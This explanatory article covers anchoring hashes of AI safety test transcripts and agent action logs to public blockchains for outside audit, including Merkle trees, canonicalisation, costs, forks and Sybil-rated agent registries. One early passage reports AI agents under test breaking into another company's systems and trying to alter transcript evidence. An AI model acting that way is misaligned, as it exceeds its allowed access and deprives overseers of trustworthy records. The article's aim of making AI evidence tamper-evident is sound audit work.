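# Anchoring off-chain AI safety proofs to a public blockchain for third-party audit

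## What does it mean to anchor an AI safety proof to a public blockchain?

Anchoring is a way to show that a file existed in its current form by a certain date, without publishing it. The owner computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and writes it into a transaction on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single party controls. The file stays off-chain, on ordinary computers. Anyone who later receives the file can compute its hash again and compare it with the one on the ledger. If the two match, the file is identical to one that existed when the transaction entered the ledger. Since 2025, researchers have proposed anchoring evidence about AI systems, such as transcripts of safety tests and logs of AI agents' actions.

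The problem with such evidence is that the developer holds it. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to its model and reports that the model refused 985 of them. Outsiders see only that number. The developer keeps the requests, the answers, the rule for counting an answer as a refusal and the exact version of the model on its own machines. If the model had refused only 945, the developer could make up the difference by editing forty lines in a log file, and the edited log would look like an unedited one.

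Results can mislead even when every score is genuine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a leading laboratory tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Developers sometimes let outside assessors in, but usually under one-off contracts, and can influence what the assessors examine and publish.

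An outsider usually cannot confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, or that the transcript is complete. Reading the test software does not help much, even when it is open source, because the code does not show which system the developer tested. A product name can refer to different models on different days, so it does not identify the tested model unless the developer also publishes a hash of each version.

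Publishing everything would settle many of these doubts, but developers have reasons not to. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are worth a great deal of money and could be dangerous if misused. Test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, and Trask and colleagues point to strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models that other researchers examined. These concerns have led to interest in evidence that an outsider can check without unrestricted access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on this theme. One application that drew particular attention was proving which version of a model is running, so that an auditor can tell whether an earlier evaluation still applies.

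AI agents, as well as people, might tamper with a log. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems of the company Hugging Face. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts that outside investigators reported that the agents had tried to alter transcript evidence. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend solely on records that the agents' environment can change.

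### The parts of an anchor

The prover is the party that ran the computation and makes a claim about it, here the developer claiming 985 refusals. The verifier is anyone who checks the claim, such as a regulator or a member of the public with a laptop.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The string must be easy to compute, and it must be infeasible to find two different files that give the same one. SHA-256, a common choice, yields 32 bytes whether the input is one sentence or a thousand transcripts. Even a small change to the input gives a very different hash. When the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd altered a single byte in the last transaction of a Bitcoin block, the combined hash of the block's transactions changed from one beginning 007ee4 to one beginning 87808e. If our developer hashes its file of 1,000 requests and answers and someone later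 changes one "complied" to "refused", the hash of the altered file will not match the original hash.

That makes a hash useful as a commitment, a published value that fixes data without revealing it. The developer can publish the hash on the day of the test and keep the harmful requests private. An auditor who later receives the file can check whether it is the same one that was hashed that day. But a hash alone doesn't hide data that someone could guess. If the developer hashed only the number of refusals, a stranger could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matches. The usual fix is to add a long random string to the data before hashing it, then disclose the string along with the data.

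A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. Only the signer's private key, which it keeps secret, can produce the signature, and anyone can check it using the matching public key, which the signer gives out. Signing the hash of its transcript makes it hard for the developer to disown the file later. As long as the private key stays secret, it also prevents a rival from filing a forged transcript in the developer's name. The signature does not show whether the model really refused 985 requests.

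*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines a blockchain as a distributed ledger of signed transactions, grouped into blocks, with a cryptographic link from each block to the one before. Each block contains the previous block's hash, so if anyone altered an old transaction, the hash of its block would no longer match the value in the next block. Other computers on the network would still hold unaltered copies. On a public blockchain, which NIST calls "permissionless", anyone can read the ledger and add to it. Our developer puts the hash of its transcript into a transaction. Three years later, an auditor can read the hash and the block's date from the ledger without asking the developer, which may have gone out of business by then.

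The hash on the chain is the anchor, and the evidence behind it, here the transcript file, is the payload. The payload stays off-chain partly because of its size and partly because data on a blockchain is not confidential without special machinery, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records the actions of AI agents. Each anchor in that system consists of a 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous anchor, and no content goes onto the chain.

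Many blockchains can also hold smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain and run by the computers that maintain it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a contract of about thirty lines that stores each new hash with the sender's address, a running number and the time of the block. With a similar contract, our developer could number its safety tests in order, and the contract could reject a second entry for test 12. This would make it harder for the developer to anchor two transcripts of the same test and later produce whichever looks better, but the developer could still run the test privately a few times first.

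### Four things that go by the name of proof

People in this field use "proof" for evidence of very different strengths. A plain record is a file, such as the developer's own transcript, and is often called a proof of existence once someone has anchored it. In a signed statement, someone vouches for the content, such as an auditor who watched the test and signs a note that the model refused 985 of 1,000 requests. A hardware attestation is a statement signed with a key held in a chip, and it identifies the software that an isolated part of the processor had loaded. A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a stated computation, such as running a particular model on a particular list of requests, was done correctly, and a verifier can check it without seeing the model's weights.

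Each kind of proof requires a verifier to trust something different. The plain record depends on the developer's honesty, and the auditor's note depends on the auditor's honesty and competence. A hardware attestation depends on the chip's manufacturer and the computer's operator, who would have to collude to defeat it, according to Trask and colleagues. A zero-knowledge proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the stated computation being the one that matters. Anchoring adds a date to any of these proofs but does not make it stronger.

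The labels do not always help readers tell them apart. The "proof-of-guardrail" proposed in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is a hardware attestation. It lets a user check that an AI agent's answer was released only after a specific open-source guardrail, a filter for unsafe behaviour, had run. This addresses the risk that developers advertise safety measures they do not apply. As Jin, Duan and colleagues warn, it does not make the answer safe, because a malicious developer could run the genuine guardrail and try to trick it.

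### From timestamps to AI evidence

The idea of anchoring is much older than blockchains. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later. By contrast, someone can alter a digital file without leaving a trace on the disk. A timestamping service could keep a copy of the file to guard against this, but it could then read the document, would have to store it and might lose it. Haber and Stornetta avoided these problems by having the client send only a hash, which the service returns with the date and a signature. However, a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

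Their main solution was to link the certificates. When the *n*th request arrives, the service issues

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here tₙ is the time, IDₙ identifies the client, yₙ is the hash of the client's document, H is a hash function and Lₙ is the link, which contains the details of the previous request and a hash of the previous link. To back-date a client's document to last March, the service would need the certificates that followed in March to contain the document's hash, but other clients already hold those certificates and have no reason to give them up. The service could still fabricate a chain of certificates, but it would have to be longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. Haber and Stornetta note that a document can be timestamped any amount of time after it is made, so in general a timestamp is evidence only against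 back-dating.

A year later Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) stated the principle in a form that still describes every anchor. One can show that a document was created after some moment by including a report of events that nobody could have predicted before then, and that it existed before some moment by using it to cause an event that other people can observe. They also used trees of hashes, now usually called Merkle trees, so that a single published value could represent many documents.

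With Bitcoin, the observable event became a block. *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper in which the pseudonymous Nakamoto set out the currency, uses timestamps because, with no bank in charge, the network has to agree which of two payments with the same coin came first. The paper starts with a server that hashes a batch of items and publishes the hash in a newspaper or an internet forum, then replaces the newspaper with computing work. Each block requires a computationally intensive search for a number that gives the block a hash of a prescribed form. To change an old block, an attacker must redo that search for it and every later block, and overtake the rest of the network. Nakamoto calculates that an attacker with a tenth of the computing power has less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding once five more blocks have followed. Three of the paper's eight references are to work by Haber and Stornetta.

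Several services have used Bitcoin's blocks to store hashes that have nothing to do with payments. Todd's OpenTimestamps, which reached a public test version in 2016, collects hashes from anyone, combines them into a tree and puts the top of the tree into one Bitcoin transaction. Timestamping ten thousand files therefore costs no more than timestamping one. OpenTimestamps' servers can go offline, but they cannot fake a date, because the verifier checks the result against Bitcoin. Todd estimated that the time in a Bitcoin block is very likely right to within two or three hours, which is accurate enough for a safety test that a company reports weeks later.

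Proposals for AI evidence followed in 2025. In June, Christoph Schnabl and three co-authors proposed *Attestable Audits*, a scheme for running safety benchmarks inside hardware that can attest to what it ran. Brömme mentions two others from that year that deal with AI agents: Li's TrustTrack, a protocol that builds identities, policy commitments and tamper-resistant traces of behaviour into the agents' infrastructure, and a design by Jan and colleagues that monitors agents through a blockchain with restricted membership. In April 2026 came *TRUST*, a framework for blockchain-based AI services that includes leaderboards with model scores on the chain. The paper promises that nobody can alter or cherry-pick the scores. A blockchain's design prevents alteration, but preventing cherry-picking depends on who decides which scores get onto the chain, as the 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena illustrate.

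The two proposals of September 2026, by Brömme and by Bindschaedler and colleagues, promise less. Brömme offers an architecture without experiments. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype of about 1,500 lines and tried it on synthetic workloads and on recorded runs of a software-writing agent. In their tampering tests it caught every edit, deletion and reordering of entries, with no false alarms, and anchoring 100,000 events cost $2.30. They exclude completeness from their goals, meaning that the recorder protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that all events do. Brömme likewise warns that a compromised logging system could suppress the real events and anchor a harmless substitute. If our developer anchors its transcript on the evening of the test, an auditor can detect any line changed the next morning. The anchor would not reveal forty lines changed that afternoon,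 because the hash would already include those changes.

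## How is an anchor made, and how does a stranger check it?

To make an anchor, the developer records an event, writes the record in a fixed byte format, hashes it, combines the hash with others into a batch and sends one value for the batch to a blockchain. To check a record, a verifier repeats the formatting, hashing and combining, then compares the result with the value on the chain. Brömme describes nearly the same process but adds a step in which the prover issues a certificate linking the anchor to details such as the event type and verification method.

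### Capture

In our example, an event is one harmful request and the model's answer. Later steps can't restore anything the developer leaves out of the record, so it needs to include the request, the answer, the verdict ("refused" or "complied"), and whatever a later reader will need to interpret them, such as a hash of the model's weights and the version of the grading rule.

Agents that act in the world need longer records. The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, stores eight fields for each action: what the model proposed to do, which guardrails evaluated the proposal, whether a human approved it, what command ran, what the command changed, which documents and earlier outputs the agent had drawn on, which versions of the code were loaded, and which other agent, if any, delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because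 its format varies between providers and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack through a poisoned document, searching the text of a plain log for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A query on the structured field returned only the relevant one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the scenarios and the queries, and they compared their recorder with bare logging, so an investigator with a mature audit system would probably see a smaller difference.

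### One format, one hash

A hash function works on bytes and takes no account of meaning. Here are two ways to write the same record in JSON, a common text format for data:

```
{"id": 417, "verdict": "refused"}
{"verdict": "refused", "id": 417}
```

Any program would read the same facts from both lines, but their bytes differ, so their hashes are unrelated. If the developer's database returns the fields in a different order three years later, a genuine transcript will fail the check.

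The remedy is canonicalisation, converting every record to one agreed byte form before hashing it. For JSON, the RFC Editor's *RFC 8785* defines such a form, with a fixed field order and strict rules for writing values. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects AI agents, reordering named fields should leave the hash unchanged, but reordering items in a list should change it, since their order may matter (as it does for the turns of a conversation). In this design, whether 1 and 1.0 give the same hash depends on how the software represented the number before canonicalisation. Because these details are easy to get wrong, Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid JSON and use CBOR, a binary format with rules that fix the order of fields and the encoding of numbers.

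Brömme (2026) states in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* that each object must have one valid code, and each code must stand for one object. Always producing the same output isn't enough. If a program always writes "1/2" but the program that reads the data also accepts "2/4" as the same value, the object still has two valid codes.

Real systems have had this defect. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and the pair (r, n − s), where n is a known constant, is also a valid signature on the same message. Anyone can compute the second pair without the private key. If an auditor signs a note about our developer's test, and the developer hashes the note together with the signature, anyone could produce another version of the note that passes the signature check but has a different hash. The Ethereum blockchain fixed this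 for its transactions by rejecting the larger of the two values of s.

The opposite defect is encoding two different objects the same way. If the grading software writes 0 both when the model complied and when the grader crashed, the two events produce the same bytes and therefore the same hash, so an auditor can't distinguish them afterwards. A similar problem occurs when a record contains the field "verdict" twice, once with "refused" and once with "complied". Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so a developer and an auditor could confirm the same hash but read opposite results. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, requires the receiver to reject such a record before an ordinary parser can discard one of the values.

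An auditor's check can fail because two programs format numbers differently, so a failed check is not in itself evidence of fraud. The developer therefore has to publish its formatting rules along with its anchors, or keep a copy of the exact bytes it hashed.

### A thousand transcripts under one hash

With a Merkle tree, our developer can anchor all 1,000 transcripts in one transaction, and an auditor can still check each transcript separately. Anchoring each transcript on its own would take 1,000 transactions. Hashing the whole file once would also take only one transaction, but an auditor who wanted to check a single transcript would then need all the others, including the harmful requests in them.

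To build the tree, the developer hashes every transcript, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. That turns 1,000 hashes into 500. Repeating the step gives 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, the Merkle root. (Where a level has an odd number of hashes, one common method pairs the last with a copy of itself.) The ten rounds of pairing give the tree a depth of 10. Only the root, which is 32 bytes long, has to go on the chain.

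Suppose an auditor receives transcript 417 and wants to check whether it is under that root. The auditor hashes it and combines the result with the hash of transcript 418 to get the hash of the pair. The next step requires the combined hash of 419 and 420, then that of 421 to 424, and so on up to the combined hash of 513 to 1,000. These ten hashes are the inclusion proof, which takes 320 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. If the last computation gives the anchored root, transcript 417 was in the batch. To pass off a different transcript, the developer would have to find another input with the same hash somewhere along the path, which is infeasible.

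Doubling the number of transcripts adds one hash to the proof, so a million transcripts would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to the actions of AI agents, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs a 3 KB proof.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look for wrongly issued website certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify its current version. In Laurie's draft of that standard, the two kinds of hash in the tree are

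leaf = H(0x00 || d) and node = H(0x01 || left || right),

where d is a record, || means joining two strings of bytes, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that mark the kind of hash. Without the marks, someone could take the two hashes beneath an inner node, 64 bytes in all, and present them as a record that lies under the root. Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, a system for investigating exchanges between AI agents, use longer marks. Theirs also keep a hash of a record from passing as a hash of the relationship between two records.

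A less obvious problem arises when a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes. Our tree has a level of 125, each covering eight transcripts, and the usual method copies the last hash to make the number even. The root is therefore the same whether the list contains 1,000 transcripts or 1,008 with the last eight repeated, so the root alone doesn't show how many tests the developer recorded. Alshammari and colleagues, whose trees have this property, also sign a hash of the complete file, which fixes the length of every list. The Certificate Transparency tree avoids copies by splitting the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, here into 512 and 488. Our developer could also number the transcripts and state the total in the first record.

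### The Agent Flight Recorder

The developer can build the tree for a 1,000-request test when the test ends. But an agent may run for days, and if the operator waited until Friday to anchor Monday's events, an intruder could rewrite them on Tuesday. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore designed their recorder to anchor events throughout the run.

The recorder splits each event into a payload and a small event record. The payload holds the full content, which the recorder can encrypt and store separately. The event record holds a hash of the payload, a sequence number and some readable details, such as the time and the name of the tool. The hashes that protect the log cover only the event records, so an outsider can check the log without seeing any payload.

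Each record also contains the hash of the record before it. This hash chain fixes the order of events, because moving or removing one breaks the link in the next. After a set number of events, 100 in most of the tests, the recorder closes the batch (an "epoch", in the authors' term) and builds a Merkle tree over it. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, the value that goes on the chain is

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁),

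with 32 zero bytes in place of the previous value for the first batch. Because each R depends on the one before, nobody can drop a whole batch without leaving a gap: the next anchor would refer to a value that no surviving batch produces. If our developer recorded its test this way, it would have ten batches of 100. An inclusion proof would need seven hashes, since 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of two above 100, and the verifier would also need the previous R, which is on the chain.

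Encrypting the payloads allows selective disclosure, in which an auditor reads some events and not others. The recorder starts from a master secret and derives a key for each batch, then derives a key for each event from the key of its batch:

batch key Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch number)
event key = HKDF(Kₜ, event number)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody can feasibly recover its input from its output. An auditor who receives the keys to three events can decrypt those three and check them against the hashes in their records, but learns nothing about the keys to the other 97.

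This would suit our developer, which wants to keep most of its harmful requests private. Once the anchors are on the chain, the auditor could pick 100 of the 1,000 transcripts at random to read. If the developer had marked 40 compliant answers as refusals, the auditor would have about a 99% chance of reading at least one of them. The method would not expose a developer that had rewritten the answers before recording them.

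Selective disclosure depends on the operator's cooperation. A court that compelled the operator to hand over a batch key would expose every event in that batch. Guessable payloads still need a random string added to them even when they are encrypted, because the record contains a hash of the unencrypted text.

### What recording and anchoring cost

In tests with 10,000 synthetic events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. The hash chain accounts for nearly all of the difference, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer. Once per batch, the recorder also builds the tree and signs a transaction, which takes about 30 milliseconds and can happen in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

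The published figures for what an anchor costs in money are out of date. Ethereum measures computation in gas, and a transaction's fee is the gas it uses times the current gas price, which is quoted in gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency). Bindschaedler and colleagues put their contract on Base Sepolia, a test network, and sent it 100 anchors, which used about 91,800 gas each on average. Most of that gas probably went to storage, since each new storage slot uses 22,100 gas, while a plain transfer of ether uses 21,000, according to CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026).

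To convert gas to dollars, Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed an ether price of $2,500 and a gas price of 30 gwei on Ethereum. They assumed a gas price of 0.01 gwei on a secondary network, which executes transactions itself and publishes them to Ethereum in bulk. At those rates, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on the secondary network.

Gas on Ethereum is now far cheaper. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide on the Ethereum project's website, puts the average for April near 0.5 gwei and describes 10 to 30 gwei as an outdated default. On 26 November CoinLab measured a median of 0.062 gwei, with ether at $1,692. At those prices, the same 1,000 anchors would have cost about $10.

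| Events per batch | Unprotected window | Anchors per 100,000 events | Ethereum, assumed fees | Secondary network, assumed fees | Ethereum, fees of 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 | about $96 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 | about $10 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 | about $1 |

The time between anchors is an unprotected window, because an intruder who takes over the agent's computer can still rewrite whatever the recorder has logged since the last anchor. Larger batches need fewer anchors but lengthen this window. For an agent that produces one event per second, a ten-second window on Ethereum would have been far too expensive at the assumed fees, but at November's fees it costs about a tenth of a cent per event. Operators can also, as Brömme suggests, anchor high-impact events such as human approvals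 or data transfers at once and leave routine messages for a periodic batch.

The projected cost for the secondary network overstates one charge and omits another. According to Base's *Configuration Changelog*, the minimum gas price on Base, the live network to which the test network belongs, has been 0.005 gwei since February 2026, half of what Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. But the projection leaves out Base's charge for publishing each transaction to Ethereum, which is typically larger than the gas charge. Even without the publishing charge, Base's minimum gas price is only about 12 times lower than Ethereum's price in late November, whereas the paper's assumptions make the secondary network 3,000 times cheaper. For a developer that anchors a few safety tests a year, cost is no longer a reason to avoid Ethereum.

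These prices change quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026) reports that ether closed at $1,328 on 5 December. At that price, the dollar cost would fall by another fifth if the gas price stayed the same. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026) shows how far the network's income can swing within a month. An operator that anchors every few seconds should budget for a return to higher fees, or let its batches grow when fees rise.

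### Checking a record

Three years after the test, an auditor who has never dealt with our developer wants to check transcript 417. The developer hands over the encrypted payload and its key, the event record and the inclusion proof, and says which transaction to look up. With the Flight Recorder, the check goes as follows:

1. Decrypt the payload and hash it. The result must equal the payload hash in the event record.
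2. Hash the event record and combine it with the hashes in the inclusion proof to get the Merkle root, then combine that with the previous anchor's value.
3. Compare the result with the value on the chain.
4. Check that each anchor points back to the one before it, so that no batch is missing.

Without the key, the auditor can still carry out steps 2 to 4, which show that the record is unchanged but reveal only its readable details. The auditor doesn't need the developer's software or a live connection to its systems. However, the developer or someone else with a copy must hand over the payload and the proof, because neither is stored on the chain.

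To confirm the figure of 985, the auditor needs all 1,000 verdicts, because checking one transcript doesn't reveal the verdicts in the other 999. This takes little computing. The verifier that Alshammari and colleagues built took a median of about 31 milliseconds to check a trace with 1,000 hashed items. It works offline from a signed receipt, so that time includes no blockchain lookup. It also reports missing evidence separately from altered evidence. The Flight Recorder's verifier does the same, returning "verified", "tampered" or "incomplete". An auditor should insist on that distinction, since they would need to ask different questions about a lost file than about a forged one.

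### Tampering and forks

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder by attacking a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. They edited an event, deleted one, swapped two neighbours or created a fork, meaning a second version of the log that agrees with the original up to some point and then departs from it. They repeated the attacks as they added each layer of protection, and these are the shares they detected:

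| Attack | No hashes | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | All layers, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last of the ten positions, because no later record held the final event's hash. Closing the batch fixed this, because the tree included that hash.

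The last row matters most for a safety audit. In the first row, the attacker changes an event but leaves the later hashes as they were. Someone who controls the whole log can also recompute every later hash and rebuild the trees, producing an internally consistent fork. Our developer has that control, so it could show a regulator a log with 945 refusals and its customers one with 985, and both would pass every internal check. Showing different versions of a record to different people is called equivocation, and the only way to expose it is to compare each version with something outside the developer's control. With the anchor in place, the roots of the forked batches did not match the chain at any of the ten positions.

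These percentages confirm that the program does what its design implies, but they don't estimate how often it would catch a real intruder. The tamper tests were single runs on synthetic events, and the recorded agent runs, with 38 events in total, served only to check the recorder's speed. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five anchoring mechanisms on paper, but they tested only the blockchain and not alternatives such as a commercial timestamping service. The fork result therefore supports keeping a commitment outside the operator's reach, but it doesn't show whether the commitment has to be on a blockchain.

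A verifier can use an anchor to detect a fork only if they know which contract and sending address to check. Anyone can write to a public blockchain, so our developer could anchor the log with 945 refusals through one contract and the log with 985 through another. Each audience would find a matching value on the chain. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues have each operator announce off-chain, for instance in a signed statement, which contract it uses and which address sends its anchors. If that address anchors two different values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. The announcement has to reach everyone in the same form and before the test, because a developer that could name its contract afterwards could choose the one with the better result.

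## What does the chain prove, and what does it only timestamp?

Before a transaction enters a block on Ethereum, the computers that maintain the chain check that the sender's signature is valid and that the sender can pay the fee. If the transaction calls a smart contract, they also run the contract's code. They treat everything else in the transaction as plain data, so they would accept the hash of an unrelated file just as they would accept the hash of a safety test.

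What an anchor establishes therefore depends on what the developer sends and what the contract does with it. A contract can store a bare hash, a signed statement or the verdict of a named validator, or it can verify a proof itself and record the result. The chain checks something about the computation behind the 985 refusals only when the contract verifies a proof.

| What the contract records | In our example | What the chain's computers check | What a verifier must find out elsewhere |
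|---|---|---|---|
| A bare hash | The Merkle root of the 1,000 transcripts | The sender's signature and fee | Who wrote the transcripts, and whether they are genuine |
| A signed statement | An auditor's note that the model refused 985 of 1,000 requests | At most, that a certain key signed the note | Who holds the key, and whether the note is true |
| A named validator's verdict | A score of 100 from a testing firm that the developer named | That the score came from the firm's address | How the firm arrived at the score |
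| The result of verifying a proof | A proof that a model with a given hash gave 985 answers that a given grader counts as refusals | That the proof is valid for that statement | Whether the model, the requests and the grader are the right ones |

### A bare hash

A bare hash shows only that a file existed no later than its block and has not changed since. If our developer runs its test in March and anchors the transcripts in June, the chain shows only the June date. The anchor also doesn't establish authorship. A transaction is usually public while it waits for a block, so a stranger could copy the hash, offer a higher fee and anchor it first. The stranger couldn't produce the transcripts, but someone with a leaked copy could, and would also have the earlier anchor. Our developer can guard against this by writing its name into the record before hashing it. Nor does the anchor show that the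 transcripts are genuine, because invented ones can be hashed and anchored in the same way.

### Adding an earliest date

The developer can also show that a record is no older than a certain moment. At 09:00 on the day of the test, it copies the hash of the latest Ethereum block into the first line of the record. That hash depends on the block's transactions and on every earlier block, so nobody could have known it until moments before the block appeared. If the developer anchors the finished record at 17:00, it must have completed the record between 09:00 and 17:00. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta stated this principle in 1992, and here the block hash serves as the unpredictable event.

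The earliest date applies only to the file that contains the block hash. The developer could paste this morning's hash above last year's transcripts. The developer can offer stronger evidence by making the test depend on the hash. Suppose it first anchors a pool of 10,000 harmful requests and a rule that uses a later block's hash to select 1,000 of them. The developer can't know which requests it will have to report on until that block appears, so it could run all 10,000 in advance but couldn't pick the 1,000 that make the model look best.

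The developer must also name the block in advance. Otherwise, it could choose from the roughly 2,400 Ethereum blocks produced in an eight-hour day, each of which would give a different selection. If the model refuses 94.5% of the whole pool, a single draw of 1,000 would contain about 945 refusals, while the best of 2,400 draws would contain about 969.

### How precise the date is, and when it is settled

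Since 2022, Ethereum has used proof of stake, in which participants lock up ether and take turns proposing blocks. The protocol divides time into 12-second slots, and each block's timestamp must match its slot. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected data from 750,000 consecutive Ethereum blocks, which span about 104 days, or 12 seconds per block.

Bitcoin's timestamps are less precise. Blocks arrive at irregular intervals, averaging ten minutes, and the computer that makes a block can choose its timestamp within limits. Other computers on the network accept the timestamp if it is later than the median timestamp of the previous eleven blocks and no more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. Todd therefore allowed for an error of two or three hours.

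A new block can drop out of the chain if the network settles on a competing one. A Bitcoin block never becomes formally final, but the chance of a reversal shrinks with every block that follows. People customarily wait about an hour, until five more blocks have been added, as in Nakamoto's calculation. An Ethereum block becomes final when participants holding two thirds of the locked ether have voted for it, usually within about a quarter of an hour. Anyone who later reversed it would forfeit at least a third of all the locked ether.

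Secondary networks are faster, but an anchor on one takes longer to settle than the network's block time. Base produces a block about every two seconds in the data of Xiong and colleagues, but an anchor there becomes as hard to reverse as one on Ethereum only after Base has published it to Ethereum and Ethereum has finalised the block that holds it.

Brömme accordingly defines the time of an anchor as the moment when the chain includes the commitment and, on chains that have finality, finalises it. The delay between inclusion and finality doesn't matter to an auditor who looks at our developer's test three years later, but it can matter in an investigation of an agent that went wrong ten minutes ago. If the agent's recorder anchors every 100 seconds on Ethereum, about nine of its anchors are awaiting finality at any time. If a block drops out of the chain, its anchors are rarely lost, because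 a later block can include the same transactions, but their dates change.

### The order of anchors and the order of events

Integrity and a date are all that Brömme credits to the anchor itself. His evidence model treats four other properties separately, and an operator has to supply them by other means:

- *Event order*: which event came first. The operator can number its records and link them by hash.
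- *Authentic capture*: whether the record describes what happened. Signatures made at the source and independent monitoring of the logging system help here.
- *Authorised anchoring*: whether whoever sent the hash was entitled to do so. The operator can restrict which keys may anchor, or require several people to sign together.
- *Causal traceability*: which event led to which, for example which human approval permitted a given action. Each record has to name the earlier records it depends on.

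The order of transactions on a blockchain depends on how fast each one travelled, what fee it offered, how the operator batched its records and whether the anchoring service was running at the time, so it may not match the order of the recorded events. People read event order into a blockchain more easily than any other property because blocks put transactions in a definite sequence.

Suppose an agent needs a human's approval before it sends data to another company. The human approves at 14:00:20 and the agent sends the data at 14:00:25. The operator anchors both events at once, but the second transaction offers a higher fee and gets into an earlier block. An auditor relying on the chain would conclude that the data was sent before anyone approved it, although the agent had followed the rules. The opposite error, where a violation looks like compliance, is more dangerous. An operator whose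 agent never asked for approval could write an approval after the transfer, anchor it, and then anchor the record of the transfer.

Brömme's remedy is to pass all events through a gateway that links their records in a hash chain. If the transfer's record contains the hash of the approval's record, the approval's record must have existed first, whatever the order of the blocks. But an operator that controls the gateway could still write both records after the transfer, so Brömme claims only that such links show a declared dependency. In a stricter design, the system that sends the data would refuse to send it until the approval is on the blockchain. The agent would then wait some seconds for a block, or about 15 minutes for finality, and an auditor would still have to check that the system enforces the rule.

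### A signed statement

Suppose the developer puts the auditor's signed note about the 985 refusals on the chain. If the contract only stores the note, the chain's computers handle it like any other data. A contract can also verify the signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key signed the text. A regulator still needs another source to establish that the key belongs to the auditor.

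Public blockchains already hold a large collection of signed statements, most of which are worth very little. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for Ethereum that would let AI agents from different organisations find and assess one another. Its three registries record who an agent is, what its clients think of it and whether anyone has checked its work. The identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide for the infrastructure company Alchemy. Any address can rate an agent, except those of its owner and operators.

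New addresses cost nothing, so one person can pose as many reviewers, which is known as a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues gathered every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 in total, and looked for coordinated reviewers. They flagged 73.5% of the reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no valid ratings. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

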